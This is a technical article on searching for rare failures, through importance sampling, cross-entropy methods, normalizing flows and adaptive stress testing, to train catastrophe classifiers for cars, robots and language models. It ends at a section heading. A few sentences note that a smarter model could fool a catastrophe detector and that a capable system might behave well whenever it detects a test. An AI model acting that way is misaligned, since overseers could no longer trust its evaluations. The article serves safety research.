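# Searching for rare and adversarial failures to train catastrophe classifiers

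## How a searched failure becomes a training example

A catastrophe classifier predicts whether another system's state, action or output is a catastrophe or leads to one. A catastrophe here means an outcome so bad that it should not happen even once. The classifier runs alongside a robot, a car or a language model, and its warning triggers a stop, a human takeover or a refusal. It learns from labelled examples, but a reasonably good system produces almost no catastrophes in ordinary operation. One remedy is to search for failures, usually in a simulator, and train the classifier on those found.

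A simulated racing car makes a convenient case. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained driving agents at DeepMind in TORCS, a 3D racing game, on tracks whose shape a list of twelve numbers fixes. They counted any collision with a wall as a failure, which is a stand-in for catastrophe, as nearly every study in this area needs one. Of their five agents the median crashed about once in 1,000 episodes (an episode is one run on one track), the worst once in 200 and the best once in 2,700. Now suppose someone wants a classifier that looks at a track and warns that the agent will crash on it. The procedure is a loop:

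1. A searcher, meaning any algorithm or person that looks for failures, proposes a situation. Here that is a track.
2. The system under test, here the driving agent, runs in it.
3. A labeller judges the result. In TORCS a collision check is enough. For a language model's answer the labeller is a person or another model, and can be wrong.
4. The case joins the training set with its label. Safe runs join too, because the classifier needs negatives.
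5. The engineers retrain the classifier.
6. The search starts again.

Crashes might make up half of the resulting training set, but only one in 1,000 runs on the road, or one in 100,000 for a safer car. At the lower rate, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of safe runs gives about 1,000 false alarms for every real crash, even if it scored well on the balanced set.

### Agent failures and classifier errors

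Step 1 doesn't specify whether the searcher looks for failures of the agent or errors of the classifier, which people often confuse. The agent fails on a track where the car hits the wall, and that track supplies a positive example. The classifier errs when it passes a track as safe and the car crashes, or when it flags a track that the car completes without trouble. Either error supplies a correction.

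Failures and useful training examples overlap only partly. A crash that the classifier already predicts with near certainty is a valid positive example but adds little to its training. A false alarm is useful for training even though it involves no failure. Missed crashes matter most for safety, and they are rarer than crashes overall. If the car crashes once in 100,000 episodes and the classifier misses 5% of crashes, random sampling finds about one miss in two million episodes.

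The targets also change at different times. Retraining the classifier changes its errors but not the car's crashes. Uesato and colleagues also mention using found failures to retrain the car. That changes when the car crashes, so an old "this track leads to a crash" label may be false for the new car. Labels on outputs stay accurate longer, since instructions for a weapon are dangerous whichever model wrote them.

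### What it costs to wait for failures

The alternative to searching is to run the system and wait for failures. If one episode in 100,000 fails, collecting 1,000 positive examples takes about 100 million episodes, and 1,000 is a small training set.

The second system in the DeepMind experiments was a simulated humanoid body whose only task was to stay standing. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues report that random testing needed 77 hours on average to produce one fall, so 1,000 falls would take almost nine years on the same equipment. Training the agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a random log of the same length would hold two or three falls, too few to fit a classifier. The team instead trained their failure probability predictor, which estimates the chance of failure from a given starting situation, on records of earlier and clumsier versions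 of the same agent.

Waiting is also a poor way to show that failures are absent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent episodes pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so n episodes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300,000 episodes without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000. The humanoid, which falls slightly less often than that, would get through 300,000 episodes without a fall about 6.5% of the time. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes above 50%, but the formula beside it gives 13.5%.) When the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 finished the evaluation without a fall, so the test could not rank those 36.

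Real vehicles would need an impractical amount of test driving. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To know that its car is worth deploying, the company must drive at least 100 million test miles, and by the rule of three about 300 million without an accident for 95% confidence. Rare failures are also a problem for language models because they run so often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that at billions of queries a day even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. A fault that appears once in 100 million queries would appear ten times a day at one billion queries a day.

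Testing the classifier on randomly sampled failures also takes a very large number of episodes. The classifier's false negative rate is the share of true catastrophes that it passes as safe. Showing that this rate is below 1% takes about 300 catastrophes held back from training, with no misses among them. If one episode in 100,000 ends in failure, collecting them takes about 30 million random episodes. Searching finds failures in far fewer episodes, but not in the proportions in which they occur in real use, so a low false negative rate on searched failures does not establish a low rate in deployment.

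### Christiano's "learning with catastrophes"

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of the loop in a May 2016 essay, which a forum later reposted as *Learning with catastrophes* by paulfchristiano (2019). His version trains the agent itself rather than a separate classifier, but most later discussion of searched catastrophes builds on its terms.

An agent A interacts with an environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, which is the full record of what A observed and did. During training, an oracle can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. The essay's example of an oracle is a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript. The oracle accepts invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before A has acted in the world. Once A is acting, there is no time to consult the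 oracle. A single catastrophic transcript from the real environment counts as total failure.

Christiano sets two conditions for calling a transcript catastrophic. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them. The second condition excludes failures that would never happen in real use, such as a self-driving car swerving because a searcher fed it a stream of camera noise.

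Given unlimited calls to the oracle, we can search all possible environments before every real episode and run A in each. Whenever we find a catastrophic transcript, we add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and search again. Christiano calls this hardening and says that it provably stops. The essay omits the proof, but the idea is a mistake bound. We assume that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Each catastrophe found is evidence for that policy over A's current one, and a competent learner needs only a limited amount of evidence. The number of additions is therefore at most the time A needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

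There are too many environments to check "all possible environments" one by one. The TORCS agent receives fifteen numbers at every step, and an episode can last 3,600 steps. Even if each observation were a single yes or no, there would be 2^3600 possible sequences, a number with over a thousand digits.

Exhaustive search is impossible, so Christiano replaces it with a game. A second agent, B, plays the environment and alternates moves with A. B wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Before each real episode, they play until B has lost N times in a row. When B wins, the transcript goes into A's data with reward −1 and into B's with reward +1. When B loses, B gets −1. Later researchers call an agent like B an adversarial environment agent. Other tractable substitutes for exhaustive search include importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often and corrects for the oversampling,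 and adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely paths to failure.

The convergence argument no longer holds after the substitution. Christiano instead hopes that B is good enough at the game that if A can defeat it, the real environment cannot cause a catastrophe either. He adds that the approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own. One weakness is that B earns the same +1 for a crash that would happen every week as for one that would happen once in a century, because the plausibility condition rules out absurd situations but doesn't account for how common the remaining ones are. The rules also don't reward variety, so B can keep winning with one trick until A learns to counter it.

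In a comment under the essay, a user called avturchin extended this game to a catastrophe classifier. He suggested training a separate network to predict the oracle's verdicts, so that the agent could consult the prediction when there was no time to ask the oracle. He also wanted the agent to prefer plans whose small variations look safe. His example of a bad plan is a car that drifts between two pedestrians. The predictor might approve this plan even though any slight change to it would kill someone. An agent that picks plans by the classifier's approval is itself a searcher, and it tends to find the classifier's false negatives.

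### Judging decisions or outcomes

In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to the assumption that some policy is safe in every environment. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle looks only at outcomes, then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, a tree could fall on the car. No policy avoids every such case, so there is no safe policy for the hardening procedure to converge to.

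Shah suggested two solutions: limit what the environment can do, or have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the essay already adopts the second, since the oracle sees actions and the first condition requires a bad decision. Shah agreed, but added that such an oracle has to decide whether the agent could have known better, so the training prevents only foreseeable catastrophes. I think this is right, and rmoehn came to agree too, having pointed out that an agent required to prevent all catastrophes would spend its effort guarding against them instead of doing its task.

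The choice of label is less clear for a classifier. A classifier trained on judgements of the agent's decisions learns to recognise when the agent is at fault. Someone who wants an alarm may also want a warning when the brakes have failed and every option is bad, and labelling by outcome is better for that. Uesato and colleagues label by outcome and instead restrict which situations can be sampled. They draw the humanoid's starting poses from runs that did not end in a fall, so that standing is possible from each pose, and they do not let the searcher propose situations outside the agent's training distribution. These restrictions make the crashes and falls fair to count against the agent, but they also keep any failure from outside that distribution out of the classifier's training set.

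When the labeller is a model, its mistakes also enter the training set. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, restated the loop for current systems in *Competing with sampling* (2025). In this version, developers build a "catastrophe detector", for instance from several copies of GPT-5 that examine an output at length, then optimise a distribution of inputs to trigger the detector while training the model not to trigger it. ARC names two main difficulties: a smarter model could fool the detector, and random sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that also flags harmless actions that happen to confuse it. A search that optimises for the detector's verdict can therefore find either real catastrophes or confusing harmless cases. If the harmless cases are easier to find, they will make up most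 of the training set.

ARC now hopes to avoid the search by estimating the frequency of catastrophe and training until the estimate is acceptably small. If a detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the joint chance is 10^−18. ARC notes that about three million samples could establish this, while direct sampling would need 10^18. But this method produces a probability and no examples, so it does little for someone who still has to build the detector.

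### Coverage

A training set of searched failures should cover the failure modes that occur in deployment. A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause, such as entering a hairpin too fast. Coverage is the share of deployment failures whose modes appear in the training set, measured by probability or by harm. By probability, it is the total deployment frequency of the modes in the training set divided by that of all modes. By harm, each mode's frequency is first multiplied by how bad its failures are.

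Coverage by probability can differ greatly from coverage by harm. Suppose hairpins cause 90 of every 100 crashes and only scrape the paint, while blind crests cause the other ten, which do fifty times as much harm each. A search that finds 10,000 hairpin crashes and no crest crashes has 90% coverage by probability but about 15% by harm, and finding more hairpin crashes would not raise either figure.

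Uesato and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for a searcher that samples from all possible failures, and note that finding one failure quickly does not require this. In an extreme case described by ARC, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes any catastrophic ones, but billions of draws may not turn one up. Those that do turn up may be wildly unrealistic, and may account for only a small fraction of the catastrophic inputs that the system is likely to meet in practice. Users may try things the testers never considered, or attack with more resources than the testers had. A capable system might also behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, so the search could find no failures even if the system were unsafe.

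Coverage is hard to measure because most of the failures it is measured against have not happened yet. It also doesn't determine how good the classifier is, since a model can fail to learn a failure mode that is in its data or generalise to one that is not. Still, the case for training on searched failures depends on whether the failures that searchers find represent the ones that matter in deployment or mainly the ones that are easy to find.

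## Importance sampling and the failures it can miss

Importance sampling has a well-developed theory, so we can work out when it finds failures in the same proportions as in real use and when it finds only the easy ones. Statisticians developed it to estimate how often a rare event happens, which has different requirements from training a classifier.

Suppose a driving agent's possible tracks fall into three regions. Region A makes up 0.001 of the tracks in real use, and the car crashes on half of them. Region B makes up 0.01, and the car crashes on one in ten. It never crashes on the rest. The crash rate is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0015, and two thirds of it comes from B, even though any single B track looks fairly safe.

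Random testing draws tracks from the deployment distribution, in which each track comes up as often as in real use, and 1,000 runs produce one or two crashes. Importance sampling draws tracks from a proposal distribution, in which dangerous tracks are common. The tester then multiplies each crash by an importance weight, which is the track's probability under the deployment distribution divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. If the proposal distribution produces a track 100 times as often as real use does, a crash on that track counts as one hundredth of a crash.

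### Why the estimate is right on average

Write p(x) for the probability of situation x in deployment, q(x) for its probability under the proposal, f(x) for the chance that the system fails in x, and r for the overall failure rate. The tester draws n situations from q, runs the system in each, and records c = 1 for a failure and c = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

The expected value of a single term is Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x). The q(x) cancels, leaving Σ p(x)f(x), which is r. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal where q(x) is above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is. If the proposal gives B zero probability, the expected estimate is 0.0005 however long the test runs.

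The tester also has to know q, at least up to a constant. A search that climbs towards the worst track it can find doesn't draw from a known distribution. The crashes it finds are real, but they have no weights, so this formula can't turn them into a rate.

### A study that misses two thirds of the crashes

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in a single study. Suppose earlier tests found only A crashes, and the tester builds a proposal that gives A a probability of 0.99, B 0.0001 and the remaining tracks 0.0099. An A crash then has a weight of about 0.001, and a B crash has a weight of 100.

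In 1,000 runs the car crashes about 495 times in A, and these crashes contribute 0.0005 to the estimate. The chance of a B crash is one in 100,000 per run, so 99% of 1,000-run studies include none. Those studies estimate the crash rate at about 0.0005, a third of the true rate, with a standard error near 3% of the estimate.

The other 1% of studies see a B crash, usually just one. That crash adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 67 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the average across studies correct. The method's true standard error is about 0.01, nearly seven times the true rate, but a tester with 495 crashes and a 3% error bar cannot see this in the data. Estimating what a search has not yet found requires other methods.

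### The best proposal

Since the mean is fixed at r, the best proposal is the one that minimises the mean square of a single term, which is Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a floor for this:

(Σ p√f)² = (Σ [p√f/√q] × √q)² ≤ (Σ p²f/q) × (Σ q) = Σ p²f/q

The two sides are equal only when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so that is the best proposal.

If the situation determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so taking its square root changes nothing. The best proposal is then the deployment distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it fails and has weight r, so one run gives the right answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing r and every failing situation.

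When the outcome still depends on chance after the situation is fixed, as it does here, no proposal removes all the variance. Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal then samples situations in proportion to p√f. The square root appears because a situation with weight w contributes w with probability f and nothing otherwise, so the typical size of its contribution (the root mean square) is w√f. For A, p√f is 0.001 × √0.5 ≈ 0.0007, and for B it is 0.01 × √0.1 ≈ 0.0032. A therefore gets about 18% of the runs and B about 82%, although an A track is five times as likely to produce a crash.

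| Proposal | Draws from A | Draws from B | Runs for a 10% standard error | A's share of crashes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment distribution | 0.1% | 1% | 67,000 | 33% |
| Narrow proposal | 99% | 0.01% | 4.4 million | over 99.9% |
| Best proposal | 18% | 82% | 570 | 53% |
| A and B only, in natural proportion | 9% | 91% | 630 | 33% |

The narrow proposal needs 67 times as many runs as random testing, while the best one needs less than a hundredth as many. The last column matters for collecting training examples, because even the best proposal for estimation overrepresents A. More than half of the crashes it finds come from A, which causes only a third of crashes in real use. Drawing from A and B in their natural proportions takes about 12% more runs but matches the mix of crashes in real use, so it seems the better choice for training.

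In practice nobody knows f, so Uesato and colleagues use their failure probability predictor instead. They draw situations from the deployment distribution, keep each with probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and run the agent only on those they keep. Querying the predictor takes almost no time compared with running the agent. Prediction errors make the estimate less efficient but don't bias it, as long as the predictor never outputs zero for a situation where the agent can fail.

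The dangerous error is to underestimate f somewhere, though taking the square root considerably reduces the effect. If the predictor put B's crash chance at one in a million when the truth is one in ten, B would still get 1.4% of the runs, and three-quarters of 1,000-run studies would see at least one B crash. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples the method would often underestimate the failure rate in such cases. They suggest running random testing alongside it and using the random-testing estimate whenever that testing finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs. In the two-region example, 10,000 random runs would produce about 15 crashes, compared with the five predicted from the narrow estimate of 0.0005.

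They also argue that their estimator must reach every kind of failure, since a badly undersampled kind would make the variance explode. In the two-region example the explosion shows up in one study in a hundred, so a tester could easily run the method many times without seeing it. Their evidence is better than the argument, because they had reference failure rates from millions of random runs to compare against. Still, their main test accepted any estimate within a factor of three of the reference, and an estimator that never saw B would land right on the edge of that range. (They report that tighter and looser tolerances gave similar results.)

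### How many runs are enough

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general result for how many runs are needed. For each failing situation x, the ratio p(x)/(r × q(x)) compares how often x appears among real failures with how often the proposal draws it. Let L be the average of the logarithm of this ratio over failures as they occur in deployment, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the distribution of real failures. If the log ratio is concentrated near L, about e^L runs are both necessary and sufficient to estimate r with small relative error.

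More precisely, with e^(L+t) runs, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log ratio > L + t/2). With e^(L−t) runs, the probability that the estimate is at least 1 − δ times the true value is at most e^(−t/2) + Pr(log ratio ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ). Both Pr terms are over real failures, and the rule of thumb is useful only if they are small.

For the narrow proposal, the log ratios are not concentrated near their mean, L. The ratio is about 0.67 for an A crash and 67,000 for a B crash, so the logarithms are −0.4 and 11.1. One third of real crashes have the first value and two thirds the second, which makes L about 7.3. The rule of thumb therefore gives a sample size of e^L, or about 1,400 runs, but that many runs include a B crash only 1.4% of the time. The rule fails because no crash has a log ratio near 7.3. The full inequality still holds, and it bounds the average error below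 15% after about three million runs. Proposals that cover some failure modes well and others badly will tend to break the concentration condition in this way, and these are the proposals a tester needs to be warned about.

A sharper condition comes from Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They prove that the estimate converges if and only if the same ratio, divided by the number of runs, shrinks to zero for real failures. Their theorem concerns sequences of problems, so it gives a scale and not a cut-off. Here the scale is 67,000, and the number of runs must be far above it. (At 67,000 runs, half of all studies still contain no B crash.)

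Beh and colleagues also show that a proposal which makes failures much rarer than they are in deployment is no improvement on random testing in this sense. This is easy to avoid, and the narrow proposal does so by raising the crash rate from 0.15% to 50%. Their more useful result is that an estimate can go wrong even while the expected number of failures found grows without limit. Finding many crashes is therefore weak evidence that the search has covered the ones that matter.

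In the best case for importance sampling, inputs follow a bell curve and failure means crossing a single flat boundary. The number of runs needed with the best bell-shaped proposal then doesn't increase as failures get rarer, while random testing needs many times 1/r runs, where r is the failure rate. But the proposal has to point towards the boundary, and if its direction stays off, the divergence grows without limit. It is not known whether this gain carries over to failure regions of other shapes. There is also a conjecture that random testing may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to work.

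Testers usually judge convergence by the variance computed from their own data. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the test will very probably declare convergence, whatever the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof is far too large to reach in practice, but they show the same failure in a simple coin-tossing example with up to a million draws. The theoretical variance can mislead in the opposite direction. Sanz-Alonso (2016) notes in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that it can be infinite while the typical error is moderate.

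As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many repetitions and trusting the estimate if this average is below, say, 1%. If we apply this test to just one narrow study, each of the 495 crashes carries 0.2% of the weight, so the study passes. Repeating the study a few hundred times would expose the problem, since about one repetition in a hundred has a B crash that carries nearly all the weight, but this would take several hundred thousand runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample with the same structure, in which half the probability is on a single point that the proposal distribution almost never draws.

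### Working towards failure in stages

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are has to build the proposal distribution from the simulation runs. The cross-entropy method does this in stages. Suppose the simulator outputs the smallest gap between the car and the wall in each run, and a gap of zero is a crash.

1. Draw 1,000 tracks, at first from the deployment distribution, and run the car on each.
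2. Keep the 100 runs with the smallest gaps. The widest gap among them, say 80 cm, becomes a temporary definition of failure.
3. Refit the proposal to these 100 tracks, counting each by its importance weight.
4. Draw 1,000 tracks from the new proposal and repeat. The threshold drops from 80 cm to perhaps 30 cm and then towards zero.
5. Once at least a tenth of the runs are crashes, refit to the crashes, fix the proposal, draw a fresh batch and compute the weighted estimate.

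Step 3 refits the proposal q to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and q. The only part of that divergence that depends on q is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(x) over failures. Minimising it is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood with weighted data.

Multilevel splitting uses the same series of thresholds but doesn't change the probabilities. It calculates the crash rate by multiplying the chance of coming within 80 cm by the chance of coming within 30 cm given that, and so on down to a distance of zero.

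1. Run 1,000 ordinary episodes and keep the 100 that came closest to the wall.
2. Copy each of them ten times, restart every copy from the moment it crossed the threshold, and let chance play out afresh.
3. Keep the closest tenth of these, copy again, and continue until the copies crash.
4. Multiply the fractions that survived each stage.

If one tenth of the runs survive each stage, five stages reach a crash rate of one in 100,000 with about 5,000 runs. The same number of random runs would have a 5% chance of containing a crash. Structural reliability engineers use a version called subset simulation, which makes small random changes to the surviving cases and accepts only changes that stay past the threshold. A closely related method, sequential importance sampling, appears in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues,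 2025). This method resamples weighted cases at each stage and then moves them towards regions that are likely under the next stage's distribution.

Both methods need a graded score. If the simulator reports only "crash" or "no crash" and crashes happen once in 100,000 runs, the first 1,000 runs are almost always tied at "no crash". It is then impossible to pick out the tenth of runs that came closest to crashing, so the cross-entropy method has nothing to fit and splitting has no intermediate level. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for using neither. They use earlier, weaker agents in place of intermediate levels, which depends on those agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. They say the approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A language model's answer usually has no natural distance from catastrophe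 either. Another model can supply a score, but with the same risk of harmless false leads as ARC's catastrophe detector.

A graded score can also lead the search away from a failure mode. Suppose that on B tracks the car either crashes or passes with plenty of room. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 runs contain no B crash, and in that case no B track is among the closest 100. If the proposal is refit to those 100, later batches will seldom include B tracks. Splitting has the same weakness, since every later run descends from a survivor of the first stage.

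### Proposals learned by normalizing flows

The fitted proposal is often a bell curve or a mixture of several bell curves. When two failure modes lie far apart, a single bell curve wide enough to cover both places most of its draws in the safe region between them. Recent work instead uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the tester can compute the exact probability density of any draw, and therefore its importance weight.

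Kruse and colleagues trained a flow on ordinary simulator runs and then searched its latent space, the input space in which points follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. They compared this with searching the ordinary space of outcomes for a wheeled robot, a drifting racing car and an F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. For the racing car, the cross-entropy method in latent space came within about 4% of the true failure rate, and repeated trials varied by about one percentage point. In ordinary space, the average estimate was closer, only 1% too low, but individual trials varied by 66%. For the robot, the latent searches overestimated the failure rate by almost half, and sequential importance sampling in ordinary space did better.

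The F-16 results look much like those of the narrow proposal. In ordinary space, the cross-entropy method estimated a failure rate of essentially zero in all 20 trials, when the true rate was 0.43%. In latent space, its estimate was 61.5% too low, but the 20 trials agreed to within about 0.1%, so anyone judging by that agreement would have trusted it. Missed failures are one possible cause, since the learned proposal reached only 59% of real failures on the paper's coverage measure, though errors in the flow or in the approximate failure region could also contribute. The flow was trained on a million simulated flights. At a rate of 0.43%, about 4,300 of them would be failures, and counting these would give the rate to within about 1.5%. The method makes more sense when one flow is reused for many definitions of failure.

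It also relies on knowing roughly where the failures are. The score in these experiments is the distance to an ellipsoid drawn around example failures, with a separate ellipsoid for each failure mode. The F-16 had one for a steep pitch and another for low altitude. A mode that nobody has listed gets no ellipsoid, so the score doesn't guide the search toward it.

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, try to do without such examples. They use a mixture of several components that pass through one shared flow, and they penalize overlap so that the components don't all settle on the same failure mode. During training, they also draw some samples from a broad "defensive" distribution to explore areas the components have not reached. The method still needs a graded score for each case.

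One of their test problems has four separate failure regions of equal size and a failure rate of about one in 100,000. With two components, the relative error fell only from 0.51 to 0.38 as the number of cases per training round rose from 50 to 1,000. With four components, it was 0.033 at 50 cases and 0.014 at 1,000. An estimator that covered only two of the four regions would have an error of about 0.5. With four components and 50 cases per round, the method used roughly 37,000 evaluations, while random testing would need about 85 million for the same accuracy. Adding two components reduced the error much more than using twenty times as much data, but the user has to choose the number of components, and on a real system nobody knows how many failure regions there are.

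If a tester replaces a tenth of the narrow proposal with the deployment distribution as a defensive share, no weight can exceed 10, and the method never needs more than about ten times as many runs as random testing. In the two-region example, this reduces the number of runs needed from 4.4 million to about 410,000, but a 1,000-run study would still miss every B crash about 90% of the time. Helal and Elvira use defensive draws only during training and compute the final estimate from the learned mixture alone, so the estimate omits any region that training never found.

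Importance sampling is also harder for systems that act over many steps. If a proposal changes the chances at every step, the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at each step. An episode of 1,000 steps in which each disturbance is 1% more likely under the proposal than in real use has a weight of about 1/21,000. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that adaptive importance sampling scales poorly to such systems. They let the proposal depend on the current state and train it to match the distribution of failing episodes. The resulting algorithms closely resemble reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. The algorithms also draw from several proposals at once, because failing episodes often fall into separate groups.

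### From estimating a rate to training a classifier

Suppose the crashes go into a training set that is half crashes and half safe runs, and the classifier gives some track a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 for a crash. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the overall odds of a crash multiplied by how many times more common the track is among crashes than among safe runs. The overall odds were 1 to 1 in training, but in deployment they are 0.0015 to 0.9985, or about 1 to 666. Adjusting for this difference, which is called prior correction, gives odds of 9 to 666, so the score of 0.9 means a crash probability of about 1.3%. For a track to have an even chance of a crash in deployment, its raw score has to be about 0.9985.

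Prior correction changes only the overall odds of a crash, so it assumes that the crashes in the training set have the same mix as real crashes, and likewise for the safe runs. A search breaks the assumption about crashes. Suppose the safe runs come from ordinary driving and the classifier learns its training set perfectly. If the crashes have their natural mix, prior correction gives the right probabilities, 50% for A and 10% for B. If they come from the best proposal, it gives 61% and 7%, and if they come from the narrow proposal, it gives 75% for A and about one in 300,000 for B.

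The more careful remedy is to weight each training example in proportion to its importance weight. On average this restores the deployment distribution, but it has the same problem as the estimator. In 99% of 1,000-run studies, there is no B crash to reweight. Most of the rest have only one, which makes up 99.5% of the total weight of all crashes, so the classifier learns about B from a single track.

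A simpler option is to train on every run from the search, including the safe ones, without rebalancing. The chance of a crash on a given track doesn't depend on how the search chose that track, so a flexible enough classifier can learn the right probability for each region without correction, as long as it has data from that region. The best proposal would produce about 820 B runs in every 1,000, with about 80 crashes among them. The narrow proposal would usually produce no B runs, and the classifier would have to extrapolate to B from A and from about ten tracks on which the car never crashes.

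If the classifier labels B as safe, its false negative rate in deployment is at least two thirds. Its false negative rate on held-out crashes from the same search could still be close to zero, because nearly all of those crashes come from A.

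## What adaptive stress testing and adversarial agents are built to find

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adversarial environment agents are used for the first, adaptive stress testing for the second, and importance sampling for the third. Only the third has to account for every kind of failure, and engineers often don't need that. Adaptive stress testing and adversarial agents both maximise a score, which suits debugging, but a training set built this way may contain many versions of the highest-scoring failure.

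### The fastest way to find a failure

Uesato and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a searcher knows f(x), the chance that the system fails in situation x, and needs one failure in as few runs as possible. They state in Proposition 3.1 that the searcher should pick the situation with the highest f and rerun it until the system fails.

On average, no search strategy finds a failure in fewer runs than rerunning the situation most likely to fail. If m is the chance of failure in that situation, each run fails with a chance of at most m, whatever the searcher picks. The chance of getting through t runs without a failure is then at least (1 − m)^t. Adding these chances over t = 0, 1, 2, ... gives the expected number of runs until the first failure, which is at least 1/m. Rerunning the worst situation takes exactly 1/m runs on average.

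In the two-region example, the fastest searcher reruns an A track, where half of all runs crash. It needs two runs on average to find a crash, compared with ten on a B track and 667 in random testing. It never finds a B crash, although two thirds of the crashes in real use happen on B tracks.

Uesato and colleagues have only a predictor of f, and they give two reasons for not simply running its top-ranked situation. That situation may be hard to find, and its high score may be a prediction error. Their searcher draws n situations from the deployment distribution, runs the one with the highest predicted failure chance, and then draws a fresh batch. With a perfect predictor, the two-region example gives these results:

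| Track chosen for each run | Runs that crash | A's share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 33% |
| Most dangerous of 10 | 1.4% | 34% |
| Most dangerous of 100 | 10.5% | 45% |
| Most dangerous of 1,000 | 35% | 90% |
| Always the worst track | 50% | 100% |

Picking from 100 tracks finds 70 times as many crashes as random testing and distorts the mix only moderately. Picking from 1,000 roughly triples that yield but loses most of B. The best n depends on how rare the failure modes are, which the tester usually doesn't know.

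### Adaptive stress testing

A search that ignores how often situations occur can also turn up absurd ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains some failure is almost always reachable, such as an oncoming car swerving into our lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure.

At each time step t, the simulated environment receives a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. A probability model says how likely each disturbance is in the current state s_t. Adaptive stress testing looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

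p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

subject to the run ending in a failure.

Lee and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent is the searcher, and its action is the disturbance. The simulator includes the car under test, the road and the pedestrians. After each step, it returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure.

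The reward has three cases:

- On an ordinary step, the searcher receives log p(x | s), which is more negative for less likely disturbances. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total over a run is the logarithm of the path's probability.
- If the run ends in a failure, the searcher receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the run ends without a failure, the searcher pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, or a large constant if the simulator has no such measure.

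*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) combines the two penalties. The penalty for a run without a failure is α, a large constant, plus β times an optional heuristic such as the final distance between car and pedestrian. The formulation also allows an optional heuristic term at every step.

The penalty has to be large. Suppose the most likely safe run has a log-likelihood of −10 and the most likely crash has −60. If the bonus and the penalty total less than 50, the safe run scores higher and the search returns it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000 in an earlier crosswalk experiment.

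The distance heuristic matters most before the search has found its first failure. Without it, every safe run receives the same penalty, so the rewards for safe runs differ only by log-likelihood, which favours the mildest disturbances. The search then drifts towards uneventful runs until it finds a crash by chance. The heuristic corrects this, but like the graded scores in the cross-entropy method, it can steer the search away from failures that have no near misses.

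Lee and colleagues say that this reward does not distinguish degrees of failure, and that once the search has found a failure, all further effort goes into raising the likelihood of the path. The search will therefore return a scrape rather than a fatal collision if the scrape is slightly more likely.

In some systems, a failure can be detected only after a complete run. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path. They stored the steps of each run and evaluated them at the end.

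### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

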